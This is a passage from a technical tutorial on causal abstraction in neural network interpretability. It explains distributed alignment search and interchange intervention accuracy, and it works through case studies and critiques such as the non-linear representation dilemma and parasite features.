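where p(y*) is the probability that the network gives to the predicted output, and the sum runs over the batch. This is the cross-entropy loss. It is small when the network confidently gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the loss, while the network's own weights stay frozen. We can't use IIA itself as the loss, because a tiny change in R usually changes no answer and so gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

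After training, we should compute IIA on held-out pairs, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. We still have to choose the layer, the token and k, usually by trying several options for each.

For hierarchical equality, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained the rotation on 640,000 examples in about eight minutes on one graphics card. They estimated that trying every way to choose 16 of a layer's 32 units would take about 19 years.

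### The linear representation hypothesis

DAS can only find a variable that the network encodes in a linear subspace of its activations, such as a line or a plane. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts in this way. The hypothesis is true of the AND network by construction, since changing x₁ from 0 to 1 moves the hidden layer by the same amount in the same direction, whatever x₂ is.

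If a network encoded a variable along a curved surface instead, a rotation might recover it only partly, and IIA would be below 100 per cent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and mention invertible non-linear maps as a possible remedy. They expect such maps to be rarely necessary, because the connections between layers are linear. Non-linear maps also make it much easier to find a meaningless match, as the next section discusses.

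### Controls

A rotation of a large layer has so many adjustable numbers that gradient descent can find patterns even where there is no algorithm. The most direct control is to run DAS on a network with random weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this with untrained networks that took sixteen input numbers and did no better than chance on hierarchical equality. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude larger than the input.

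In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the check on LLaMA, an early open language model from Meta. They gave it random weights and searched for the variables of a yes-or-no task. IIA ranged from 0 to 69 per cent depending on the token, while always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 66 per cent. They also found directions that made the random network output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But when they changed the inputs or moved the alignment to another random network, IIA fell to 0. Learned alignments should therefore also be tested on inputs that differ from those used in the search.

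Their other controls took less work. They replaced the learned rotation with a random one to see how often the predictions come true without any real alignment. They also searched at a token that comes before the information the variable depends on, where there should be nothing to find. They then tested rival algorithms that solve the same task, because a high score is weak evidence for an algorithm if its rivals score as high.

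### Entailment and equality

Researchers first used these tests on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. As Stanford AI Lab recounts, Geiger and co-workers tried an early version in 2020 on sentences with negation, and in 2021 extended it to harder sentences with quantifiers and modifiers. The 2021 work also connected interchange interventions to the formal definition of abstraction. Researchers then had to guess where in the network each variable was, and they narrowed the options with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a variable from the activations. However, a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

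Geiger, Wu and colleagues returned to the task with DAS. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on sentence pairs that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not imply that they are not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. It reverses the first variable if the second is true. In layer 9 of 12, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent on the interventions that guided the search, using 256 rotated coordinates for each variable. When the researchers replaced the rotation with the nearest assignment of whole units, IIA fell to 51 per cent.

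On hierarchical equality, the rotation had a perfect score, while the nearest assignment of whole units reached at most 73 per cent. The result also depended on the layer. The best score fell to 67 per cent in the second hidden layer and 53 per cent in the third, probably because the network has begun to combine the two relations by then. A researcher who looked only at these later layers would have rejected the right algorithm.

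A simpler algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the relation of the first pair, scored 99 per cent in the first layer. This result is consistent with the pairwise algorithm, because marginalising B₂ in that algorithm gives the simpler one. A network that implements the pairwise algorithm should therefore pass the tests for both.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then searched inside each aligned subspace for a smaller one that held the identity of a single word or object. In BERT they found one, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent, so the subspace aligned with the entailment variable stored the identities of the two words. In the equality network the same search reached only 51 per cent, about chance, so that network stores whether the objects match without storing which objects they are. A perfect IIA for a variable is therefore possible whether the network has computed that variable or still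 stores the information needed to compute it.

### Boundless DAS and the price-tagging task

Ordinary DAS requires us to fix the number of dimensions for each variable in advance. In a language model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, trying every size is impractical. Wu and colleagues' extension, Boundless DAS, learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each variable a stretch of the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Coordinate number i belongs to the stretch to the degree

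mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The new value of each coordinate is a mixture, with a share mᵢ from the source and the rest from the base. A large β makes the boundaries soft enough for gradient descent to move them. As training lowers β, the boundaries sharpen until each coordinate is either in or out.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say yes only if an amount lies between two prices. If the range is 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, for example, the right answer is yes for 3.50 and no for 9.50. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly.

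| Proposed algorithm | Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | the same, and whether it is below the upper price | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point distance | the mid-point of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | the range itself | 72% | about 60% |

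A random rotation scores higher for the last two because those swaps leave the predicted answer unchanged more often. We should therefore compare each score with its own baseline. This widens the gap between the boundary algorithms and the others. An IIA of 90 per cent can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

The alignments also kept working after changes that had made the random network's alignments fail. Directions found by searching on the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 95 per cent on 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 83 per cent both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". Representing each variable took only 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions. These results are good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with each price separately, though they cover only one narrow task on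 a model from 2023.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each research group in these studies chose its own task and tests, which made it hard to compare methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues uses the same tasks, pairs of inputs and score for every method. In one part of it, participants try to find the variable of a given algorithm in a language model. They submit a location in the model, a way to re-express the activations there, and the coordinates that hold the variable. The organisers score most submissions by IIA, on a test set that participants can't see.

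One task is two-digit addition, where the proposed algorithm adds the units first and carries a one into the tens when needed. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If we take the first sum as the base and replace its carry with the carry from the second, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42, and the model should do the same.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that choose coordinates without knowing the algorithm. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A learned mask then selects the features that best match the variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores beside those of new entries. For Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, the IIA in the best layer was as follows:

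| Method | Position of the answer | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91% | 64% | 65% |
| Mask over the original coordinates | 73% | 59% | 58% |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 65% | 57% | 55% |
| Swap of the whole vector | 68% | 53% | 45% |

DAS does best on all three variables. The sparse autoencoder does no better than the original coordinates, which surprised many people who had hoped its features would be the natural units of a network. The comparison somewhat favors DAS, because DAS learns directions for the variable in question, while the autoencoder's features were learned beforehand. But both the masks and DAS learn from the same algorithm's predictions, so this is still a fair test of whether the autoencoder's features help.

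Swapping the whole vector is a useful control. In the multiple-choice task, it scored 100 per cent on the letter of the answer in at least one layer. By that layer the vector already contained the finished answer, so swapping the vector carried that answer over. The swap did worse on the position of the answer because it also moved the letter.

One team later added non-linear steps to DAS and raised the best score for the country from 64 to 79 per cent. The same change did not improve the score for the carry in the version they tested. Arad and colleagues warn that such gains need more controls, because a flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

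### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* used DAS to choose between two plausible accounts of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock. The model could therefore start at August and move six steps round the circle. Or it could treat August as 8, compute 8 + 6 = 14 as it would for any numbers, and convert 14 to February. The paper also tested days of the week, hours of the day and ordinary addition.

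They first looked for where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. At the last token of the question, they used DAS to find a separate 8-dimensional subspace for each quantity. If the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", swapping in the source's starting month should make the model answer December. Just before the second half of layer 18, such swaps succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer rose to 100 per cent. Separate searches for the other tasks gave the same pattern at the same layer.

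This showed where the model combines the two numbers, but it fits both accounts. To distinguish them, the researchers swapped activations between different tasks. For "six months after August", the circle account predicts that the model holds only February, the second month, while the addition account predicts that it holds 14. When they copied the activations in the relevant subspace from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. It also represented 3 and 15 differently, although both lead to March. Across all such swaps, more than 60 per cent produced either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 too high, and none produced a month.

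The reverse swap worked too. Copying the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months led the model to answer February. The swaps also showed that the model made some of its mistakes by adding correctly but then failing to convert the sum into a month. For the month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63 per cent of the swaps revealed the correct sum, in this case 30.

The researchers found that layer 18 represents a sum with several dials at once, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. A dial that repeats every 10, for example, shows the last digit. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than cycles of 12 months or 7 days. Turning the dials to a different sum changed the model's answer to match, for months and days as well as numbers. But the researchers had to turn them with ten times the normal strength, so the dials may be only part of what the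 later layers use. They traced the computation to 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of those in that part of the layer.

The evidence for addition is strong because the two accounts predicted different outputs for the same swap. It is less clear that addition fully explains the model's behavior, since many of the swaps between tasks failed. The model does represent the months as a circle, but at the last token the circle appears only from about layer 22, after the addition.

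### Related methods

Many other methods for studying networks are versions of the same procedure. Activation patching is the general term for overwriting activations during a run. It includes interchange interventions, as well as setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. Researchers often use it without proposing a full algorithm, just to test whether a component affects the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe this as testing a very small causal model, a chain from the input through one intermediate variable to the output.

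Causal scrubbing instead swaps in activations from other inputs where, according to the hypothesis, the swap should make no difference, and checks whether the network still performs well. The failed test for H₂ in the AND network was of this kind, since V₂ was 1 in both the base and the source. Sparse autoencoders are used at an earlier step, to supply new coordinates for a layer. We still need interventions to find out whether a feature plays the role of a variable.

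### What a middling score can mean

In Llama-3.1-8B, the carry variable has a best IIA of 65 per cent, well above the 45 per cent for swapping the whole vector but far below what a correct algorithm should achieve. A score like this has several possible explanations, and they require different responses.

The network may make mistakes, which an algorithm that always gives the right answer can't match. In Alpaca, IIA for the two boundary variables was 88 per cent on questions the model answered correctly and 71 per cent on those it got wrong. Errors can't explain the score for the carry, because Mueller and colleagues removed every pair in which the model got either input wrong.

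The search may also have failed. The variable might be in another layer or at another token, it might need more dimensions, or the network might encode it non-linearly. Gradient descent can also stop at a poor solution, so Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and kept the best result.

Or the algorithm may be only roughly right. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which studied the same Llama model, suggests how this could happen for the carry. We can add 17 and 25 on a dial with 100 marks by turning it 17 marks and then 25 more. It stops at 42 without our having to carry a one. If Llama adds two-digit numbers this way, it may have no separate carry variable. Directions that correlate with the carry would then pass some of the tests and fail others. Nobody has shown that this explains the 65 per cent, but it fits both results.

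A network may use different algorithms on different inputs. Suppose it solves hierarchical equality with the pairwise algorithm on 60 per cent of base inputs and with a lookup table on the rest. Suppose also that swapping B₁ should change the answer in half of our tests. The swap always has the predicted effect on the first group of inputs and has no effect on the second, which is the right result half the time, so IIA is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A network that uses the pairwise algorithm on every input could also score 0.8 if our swap damages its encoding one time in five.

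We can distinguish the two by computing IIA separately for different kinds of input. The first network scores 100 per cent on one group and 50 per cent on the other, and the second scores about 80 per cent on both. We have to choose the groups using a hypothesis about when the network switches algorithms, then compute the scores on new pairs of inputs, because sorting the tests by their results would always produce one group that looks perfect. If the scores differ between the groups on the new pairs, a causal model that contains both algorithms and a rule for choosing between them describes the network better. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) develops the idea of describing one network with a combination of models.

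Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search never proves that an algorithm is absent, because no search covers every encoding and researchers test only the algorithms they think of. A low score is stronger evidence against an algorithm when a rival algorithm scores high in the same network with the same method, as the boundary algorithms did in Alpaca.

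## What a successful test does and does not show

Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't prove that the network implements the algorithm. Every interchange intervention uses both the network and an alignment map, so IIA measures the two in combination. If the map is flexible enough, it can produce the right answers itself.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if we allow any invertible function as the alignment map, then under some further assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task as the network has a map that gives an IIA of 100 per cent. In that case, we couldn't tell from a perfect score which algorithm the network uses.

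### How a map can fit any algorithm

We return to hierarchical equality with three shapes and number the 81 possible inputs. If a network solves the task in some unknown way and we want to align one of its layers with the pairwise algorithm, we need a coordinate for B₁, one for B₂ and a spare one.

We first define the map on the 81 states that the layer reaches in normal runs. If these states are all different, we can write the input's number into every coordinate, so that input 12 becomes 12, 12, 12. We then read B₁ by looking up the number in B₁'s coordinate in a list that shows whether the first pair of input 12 matches.

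We take input 12 as the base and input 40 as the source, and swap the coordinate for B₁, which gives 40, 12, 12. No normal run produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We run the pairwise algorithm on input 12 with B₁ set to its value on input 40, and choose activations that make the rest of the network give the same answer. We do the same for every other mixed combination. There are 81³ − 81 = 531,360 in all, and we can give each one different activations because a small enough change to the activations doesn't change the network's answer.

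Every swap now has the predicted effect, but only because we built a table of the algorithm's answers into the map. We could have done the same for any other algorithm that solves the task. The general proof uses the same idea with real numbers as labels and works through the network layer by layer. It requires five assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
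| One could list all possible inputs | Each state needs its own label, with activations left over for the mixed states | For text and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | Otherwise two inputs would have to share a label | Almost always in transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights, if we ignore rounding |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | We have to find activations that give the answer the algorithm predicts | Usually, though some language models can't output every token |
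| The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, plus a spare one in each layer | Each variable needs a coordinate, and the spare one keeps the base's label | For most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| The network solves the task | Without a swap, the map converts the activations and then converts them back, so it can't correct a wrong answer | Depends on the network |

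### Two algorithms in one network

The second assumption matters more than it seems to. If each of the four objects is either 0 or 1, another algorithm also solves hierarchical equality. This crossed algorithm compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results match. Both algorithms return true exactly when the input contains an even number of 1s, so they give the same output on all sixteen inputs.

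Suppose a network's hidden layer copies the four inputs, and the network answers yes if the number of 1s is even. To align it with the pairwise algorithm, we re-express the layer as four new values: whether x₁ = x₂, the value of x₂, whether x₃ = x₄, and the value of x₄. This map is invertible, because we can work out x₁ and x₃ from the new values. Swapping the first value then gives the same answer as the matching swap in the pairwise algorithm, for every base and source. But we can also re-express the layer as whether x₁ = x₃, the value of x₃, whether x₂ = x₄, and the value of x₄, and then every swap matches the crossed algorithm. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100 per cent, even though the map, rather than the layer, computes the comparisons.

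The hand-built ReLU network from earlier sections fits only one of these algorithms. Its first layer is all zeros for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, because both pairs match in each input. The crossed algorithm treats these inputs differently, since x₁ equals x₃ only in the first. If we use them as two sources for the same base, the crossed algorithm predicts two different answers. The network receives the same activations both times, so it gives the same answer and fails one of the tests, whatever map we use. We can therefore rule out algorithms that need information a network discards, but language models seem to discard very little.

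A successful test doesn't show that an explanation is unique. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several different subspaces of it.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A network that implements the pairwise algorithm also passes the tests for simplified versions of it. But the pairwise and crossed algorithms can give different answers. For circle, triangle, circle, square, the pairwise algorithm answers yes because neither pair matches, while the crossed algorithm answers no. We would have to know which of them a network uses, if either, to predict how it will respond to a third shape.

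### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Constructing it requires complete knowledge of the layer's states and of how the network responds to each of them, which the paper describes as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not guarantee that gradient descent can learn such a map from a sample of inputs, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

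The researchers therefore trained maps of different complexity and measured IIA on held-out pairs. Their most flexible map was a reversible neural network, whose input we can recover from its output. They first tried it on small networks for hierarchical equality, with three layers of 16 units each. With a rotation, IIA for the pairwise algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS experiments, but with the flexible map it was close to perfect in every layer. So the conclusion that only the early layers encode the two relations depends on restricting the map to rotations.

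They then repeated the search on an untrained network with random weights. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

Yet every kind of map, even the flexible one, failed on an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. IIA stayed at about 50 per cent, even in trained networks. Further experiments suggested that the activations did contain the object's identity but the map was too small to use it. So in practice a flexible map doesn't fit every algorithm, and its failures, like its successes, are hard to interpret.

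The second task was indirect object identification. A language model receives text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, then outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The researchers tested models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. But with the flexible map, IIA was 100 per cent for models of every size when their weights were random.

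The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task. But IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can determine the answer even if the model could never produce it on its own.

IIA was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training. Ordinary held-out pairs hadn't exposed this problem because they combined names from the training data in new ways.

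The experiments also suggest that simple maps are more informative, because their scores depend more on what the model has learned. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA even before training and kept it throughout. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only as training went on. Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA followed the model's accuracy more closely.

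The researchers see this as a hint that the linear representation hypothesis is right for this task, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the rotations may also have learned part of the task.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, as some recurrent networks appear to do, but allowing any map makes the test trivial to pass. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful classifier can learn to compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They proposed limiting what a probe can memorise, or measuring its complexity along with its accuracy, but never agreed on one solution.

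### Parasite features

Using only linear maps doesn't remove the problem either. In a later paper, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can combine two unrelated parts of a network's activations so that together they behave like a variable of the proposed algorithm. They call the result a parasite feature.

Suppose a layer of a language model contains two numbers, d and s. The value of d is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, but no later layer uses d. The model outputs the verb "is" if s is negative and "are" if s is positive. Every test sentence has a singular subject, such as "the man" or "the woman", so s is always −1. We propose an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

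Our alignment map is u = 2d + s and v = d. It is invertible, since d = v and s = u − 2v. We assign u to the algorithm's gender variable. If the base sentence is about a man, (d, s) is (−1, −1), so u is −3 and v is −1. If the source is about a woman, (d, s) is (1, −1), so u is 1. Putting the source's u into the base and keeping the base's v gives s = 1 − 2 × (−1) = 3, and the verb becomes plural, as the algorithm predicts. The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but the map has turned a difference in d into a change in s.

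| Base | Source | s after the swap | Model's verb | Predicted verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | 3 | plural | plural |
| woman | man | −5 | singular | singular |
| man | another man | −1 | singular | singular |
| woman | another woman | −1 | singular | plural |

The last swap fails because it changes nothing, and the model normally uses "is" for a woman. A researcher who tested only swaps between genders would see a perfect score.

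Sutter and colleagues call a direction like d discriminative, because it separates the inputs into two groups. They call a direction like s a steering direction, because moving along it changes the output in a predictable way. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are causally unrelated in the network's normal runs.

If the network already solves the task, a parasite can pass every test. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers correctly without using a separate carry variable. Let d be 1 if the units digits produce a carry and −1 otherwise. As before, d has no effect on later layers. Let s be an amount, equal to 0 in every normal run, that the later layers add to the answer. This time we use u = 5d + s and v = d, so swapping u sets s to five times the difference between the source's d and the base's d.

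With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, d is 1 in the base and −1 in the source. The swap sets s to −10 and changes the answer from 91 to 81, which matches the output of an algorithm with a carry variable when its carry is swapped. If we exchange base and source, s becomes 10 and the answer rises from 29 to 39, which also matches. If both sums have a carry or neither does, s stays at 0 and the answer stays the same. All four kinds of swap succeed, although the model never uses d.

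### When a linear map can find a parasite

A linear map can multiply a difference along the discriminative direction by any factor k and add the result along the steering direction. The added amount has to be large enough to change the answer in a swap between groups, but small enough to leave it unchanged in a swap within a group.

Let G be the gap between the two groups along the discriminative direction, and W the widest spread within either group. Let F be a push that is certain to change the answer, and N a push that is certain not to. We need kG to be at least F and kW to be at most N, so a suitable k exists if

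F/G < N/W.

This is essentially the condition in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. It holds when the two groups are compact and far apart, which they expect to be common. The proof also requires that the network's normal answers already agree with the algorithm's, an assumption the theorem doesn't list. The addition example meets this requirement, but the gender example doesn't.

Rotations are more restricted than other linear maps. In DAS, we measure the difference between source and base along a direction and add it back along the same direction, while other linear maps can measure along one direction and write along another. With gender encoded as −1 and 1, the best rotation moves s by half the difference in d, from −1 to 0, which is not enough for a plural verb. But if the model encoded gender as −3 and 3, a 45-degree rotation would move s from −1 to 2, and DAS could find the parasite.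 Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions of this kind.

They also looked for parasites in real language models, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole layer, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. A plain rotation was less effective there, but in GPT-2 Medium the two maps did about equally well. In that model's best layer, swaps with a plain rotation made the target verb form about twelve times as likely relative to the other form.

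In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers made the topic of a short review control its sentiment by training the map to link entertainment nouns with the answer "positive" and food nouns with "negative", whatever the adjectives were. Swaps between topics made the target answer 37 times as likely, on average, relative to the other answer. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data, so a parasite can work on new words too.

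### The carry variable in Llama

The carry in addition is a more worrying case than gender determining the number of an English verb, because it was a plausible hypothesis, taken from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. DAS had reached an IIA of only 65 per cent for it in Llama-3.1-8B. With their slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues exceeded 96 per cent in layer 20. Three further tests suggest that this higher score depends on other information in the model rather than on a carry variable.

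In the first test, the researchers searched for variables that make no sense. They kept the carry as the input feature, but replaced the change of 10 in the answer with each number from 1 to 9. In one version, turning the carry on should raise the answer by 7. No sensible method of addition works this way, but IIA was at least 96.6 per cent for every number. In the small example above, we would get the same result with u = 3.5d + s instead of u = 5d + s. If the same kind of map succeeds equally well for 7 and 10, its success for 10 is weak evidence of a carry variable.

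The second test was ablation, which means removing part of the activations and checking whether the network still works. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a variation of 0.13. The drop was slightly larger than for random subspaces, but about 45 per cent of sums have a carry in the units, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model needed this subspace to carry. Sutter and colleagues caution that other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one, so ablation can't prove conclusively that a subspace is unused.

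For the third test, the researchers drew what they call an intervention landscape. They treated the two coordinates from the map as a plane, moved randomly chosen inputs to points all over it, and recorded how the output changed at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. In the landscape for the carry, sums with and without a carry lay apart, but both groups were in a region where the answer didn't change. To change the answer by 10, the researchers had to move the inputs at right angles to the line between the two groups.

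Together, these results are good evidence that the map found a parasite. They don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model could still encode one non-linearly. But they fit the suggestion in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama adds with several repeating dials, a method that might not need a separate carry variable.

### The dispute over subspace illusions

The debate over parasite features continues an earlier dispute, which Sutter and colleagues summarise. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov, Lange and colleagues described interpretability illusions that combine two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant: it could affect the output but doesn't distinguish the inputs in normal runs. A swap along a direction between the two activates the dormant one and changes the network's behaviour.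 Makelov and colleagues argued that such an intervention is unfaithful because it depends on the null space, the part of the activations that later layers ignore.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in the same year that using the null space is not a mistake in itself, because a genuine variable can lie partly in it. Suppose a layer stores a variable x twice, as (x, x), and later layers read only the second copy. The natural direction for x is the diagonal. A swap along it changes the first copy, which has no effect on later layers, but it also changes the second copy exactly as a different input would. Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers.

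I find the reply convincing as far as the null space goes, but it doesn't settle the matter.

The second number in the example with two copies varies with x in normal runs, while s in the gender example never varies with gender. Sutter and colleagues therefore object to the missing causal connection between the two directions, whether or not one of them lies in the null space. Their definition also covers more cases than the original illusions, because it allows the model to use the discriminative direction for another purpose, such as choosing between "he" and "she", and allows the steering direction to be active in normal runs on other sentences.

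Parasites are harder to detect when the swap leaves the layer in a normal state. Suppose we replace u = 2d + s with u = d + s in the gender example. Swapping u from a sentence about a woman into one about a man now gives s = 1 instead of 3, so the layer contains (−1, 1). That is its normal state for a sentence about several men, so a check for unnatural activations would find nothing wrong.

The definition's weak point is the phrase "causally unrelated", which Sutter and colleagues leave informal. They suggest two signs that two directions are unrelated. One is that the features have no connection in the training data, and the other is that moving along one direction doesn't affect what the other does. Gender and verb number are easy to judge by the first sign, but the parts of an algorithm that we don't yet understand are much harder to judge.

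### Older triviality arguments

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to perform a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace an early answer to Hilary Putnam in 1967. On this view, a system performs a computation as long as its physical states can be mapped to computational states so that changes in the physical states match changes in the computational ones.

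Putnam himself later argued that this standard is far too easy to meet. A rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun. If we label the first with the first state of a program's run, the second with the second, and so on, the rock's history will match the program's. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements a word processor under some description of its molecules.

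Testing interventions rules out the rock, because the labels cover only what actually happened, whereas a program also determines what would happen after a different input or a change to one of its variables. David Chalmers replied to the triviality arguments along these lines in the 1990s, requiring that the system divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those between the parts of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this requirement precise. Under their principle of "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the two match under interventions.

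The theorem about alignment maps raises a weaker form of the old problem. The network, unlike a rock, has to solve the task, but the map can be as arbitrary as the labels on the rock's states. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that we have to ask which mappings are admissible, and argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question.

The map with 81 numbered inputs shows why this is promising. It has no label for a pentagon, just as the list of the rock's past states has no label for its next one. If a map corresponds to a variable that the network uses, it should work for a pentagon without changes. The map for indirect objects failed a test of this kind when the names changed.

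But the sentiment parasite passed such a test, because the model represents the topic and sentiment of unfamiliar reviews in the same directions as before. One could also compare the algorithm's predictions with the network's normal behaviour on new kinds of input, which a later section discusses. This would expose the absurd gender algorithm, since the model doesn't write "the woman are", but not the carry parasite, because an algorithm with a carry variable gives the right answer to every sum.

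### The interpreter's inductive bias

A sample of swaps is compatible with many alignment maps, just as sixty examples of hierarchical equality used to train a network are compatible with about two million complete tables. The map a researcher gets from training therefore depends on the kinds of map allowed and on how gradient descent searches among them.

The interpreter therefore also needs an inductive bias, namely an assumption about how networks encode information. DAS assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. This may be wrong for a particular variable, but without some such assumption the test can't distinguish between algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends choosing the kind of map case by case. Linear maps are reasonable if there is independent reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh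 a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Several checks help to find out whether a high score comes from the network or from the map.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the subspace that the map found | The network works almost as well as before | Other parts of the network may compensate |
| Train the same kind of map on a network with random weights | IIA is about as high as in the trained network | A parasite may need directions that only training creates |
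| Train the same kind of map for a nonsensical algorithm | IIA is about as high as for the serious one | A real variable may exist even if the map can also find false ones |
| Test the map on new types of input | IIA falls sharply | A parasite can work on new inputs too |
| Draw an intervention landscape | Inputs lie outside the output regions that match their values | It is hard to draw for more than two dimensions |

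These checks can show that a result with lower IIA is better supported than one with higher IIA. The boundary variables in Alpaca scored at most 90 per cent, but their alignments also worked on new types of input. The evidence is weaker for the carry variable in Llama, which scored over 96 per cent.

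## Learning an abstraction from data without a hypothesis

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn where a network encodes a variable, but a researcher first has to propose the variable. We can propose one for addition because we know how to add. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) points out that we can't do this for a system we don't understand, such as a network that predicts how proteins fold.

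Some methods try to learn the high-level variables from data. Since several high-level models can fit the same network, each method needs an assumption to select one.

### Grouping states that have the same effect

The simplest assumption is that two low-level states belong together if they have the same effects. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) applies this assumption to images. The low-level variables are pixels, and the effect is a yes-or-no response from a person, animal or machine that sees the image. An intervention replaces the image and changes nothing else.

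In the main example, an image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes the response more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on the response, but a hidden factor both puts the vertical bar in the image and makes the response more likely. Suppose the hidden factor is on half the time, and the response has a probability of 0.1, plus 0.3 if there is a horizontal bar and 0.5 if the hidden factor is on.

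| Image | Probability of a response when we only observe | Probability when we choose the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Vertical bar | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.65 |

When we choose the image ourselves, the vertical bar no longer indicates whether the hidden factor is on. The probability for an image without bars is therefore the average of 0.1 and 0.6. The four images have only two effects, so they fall into two groups, and the high-level variable is whether the image contains a horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a spurious correlate, because it helps to predict the response, in this case more than the horizontal bar does, but changing it does not affect the response.

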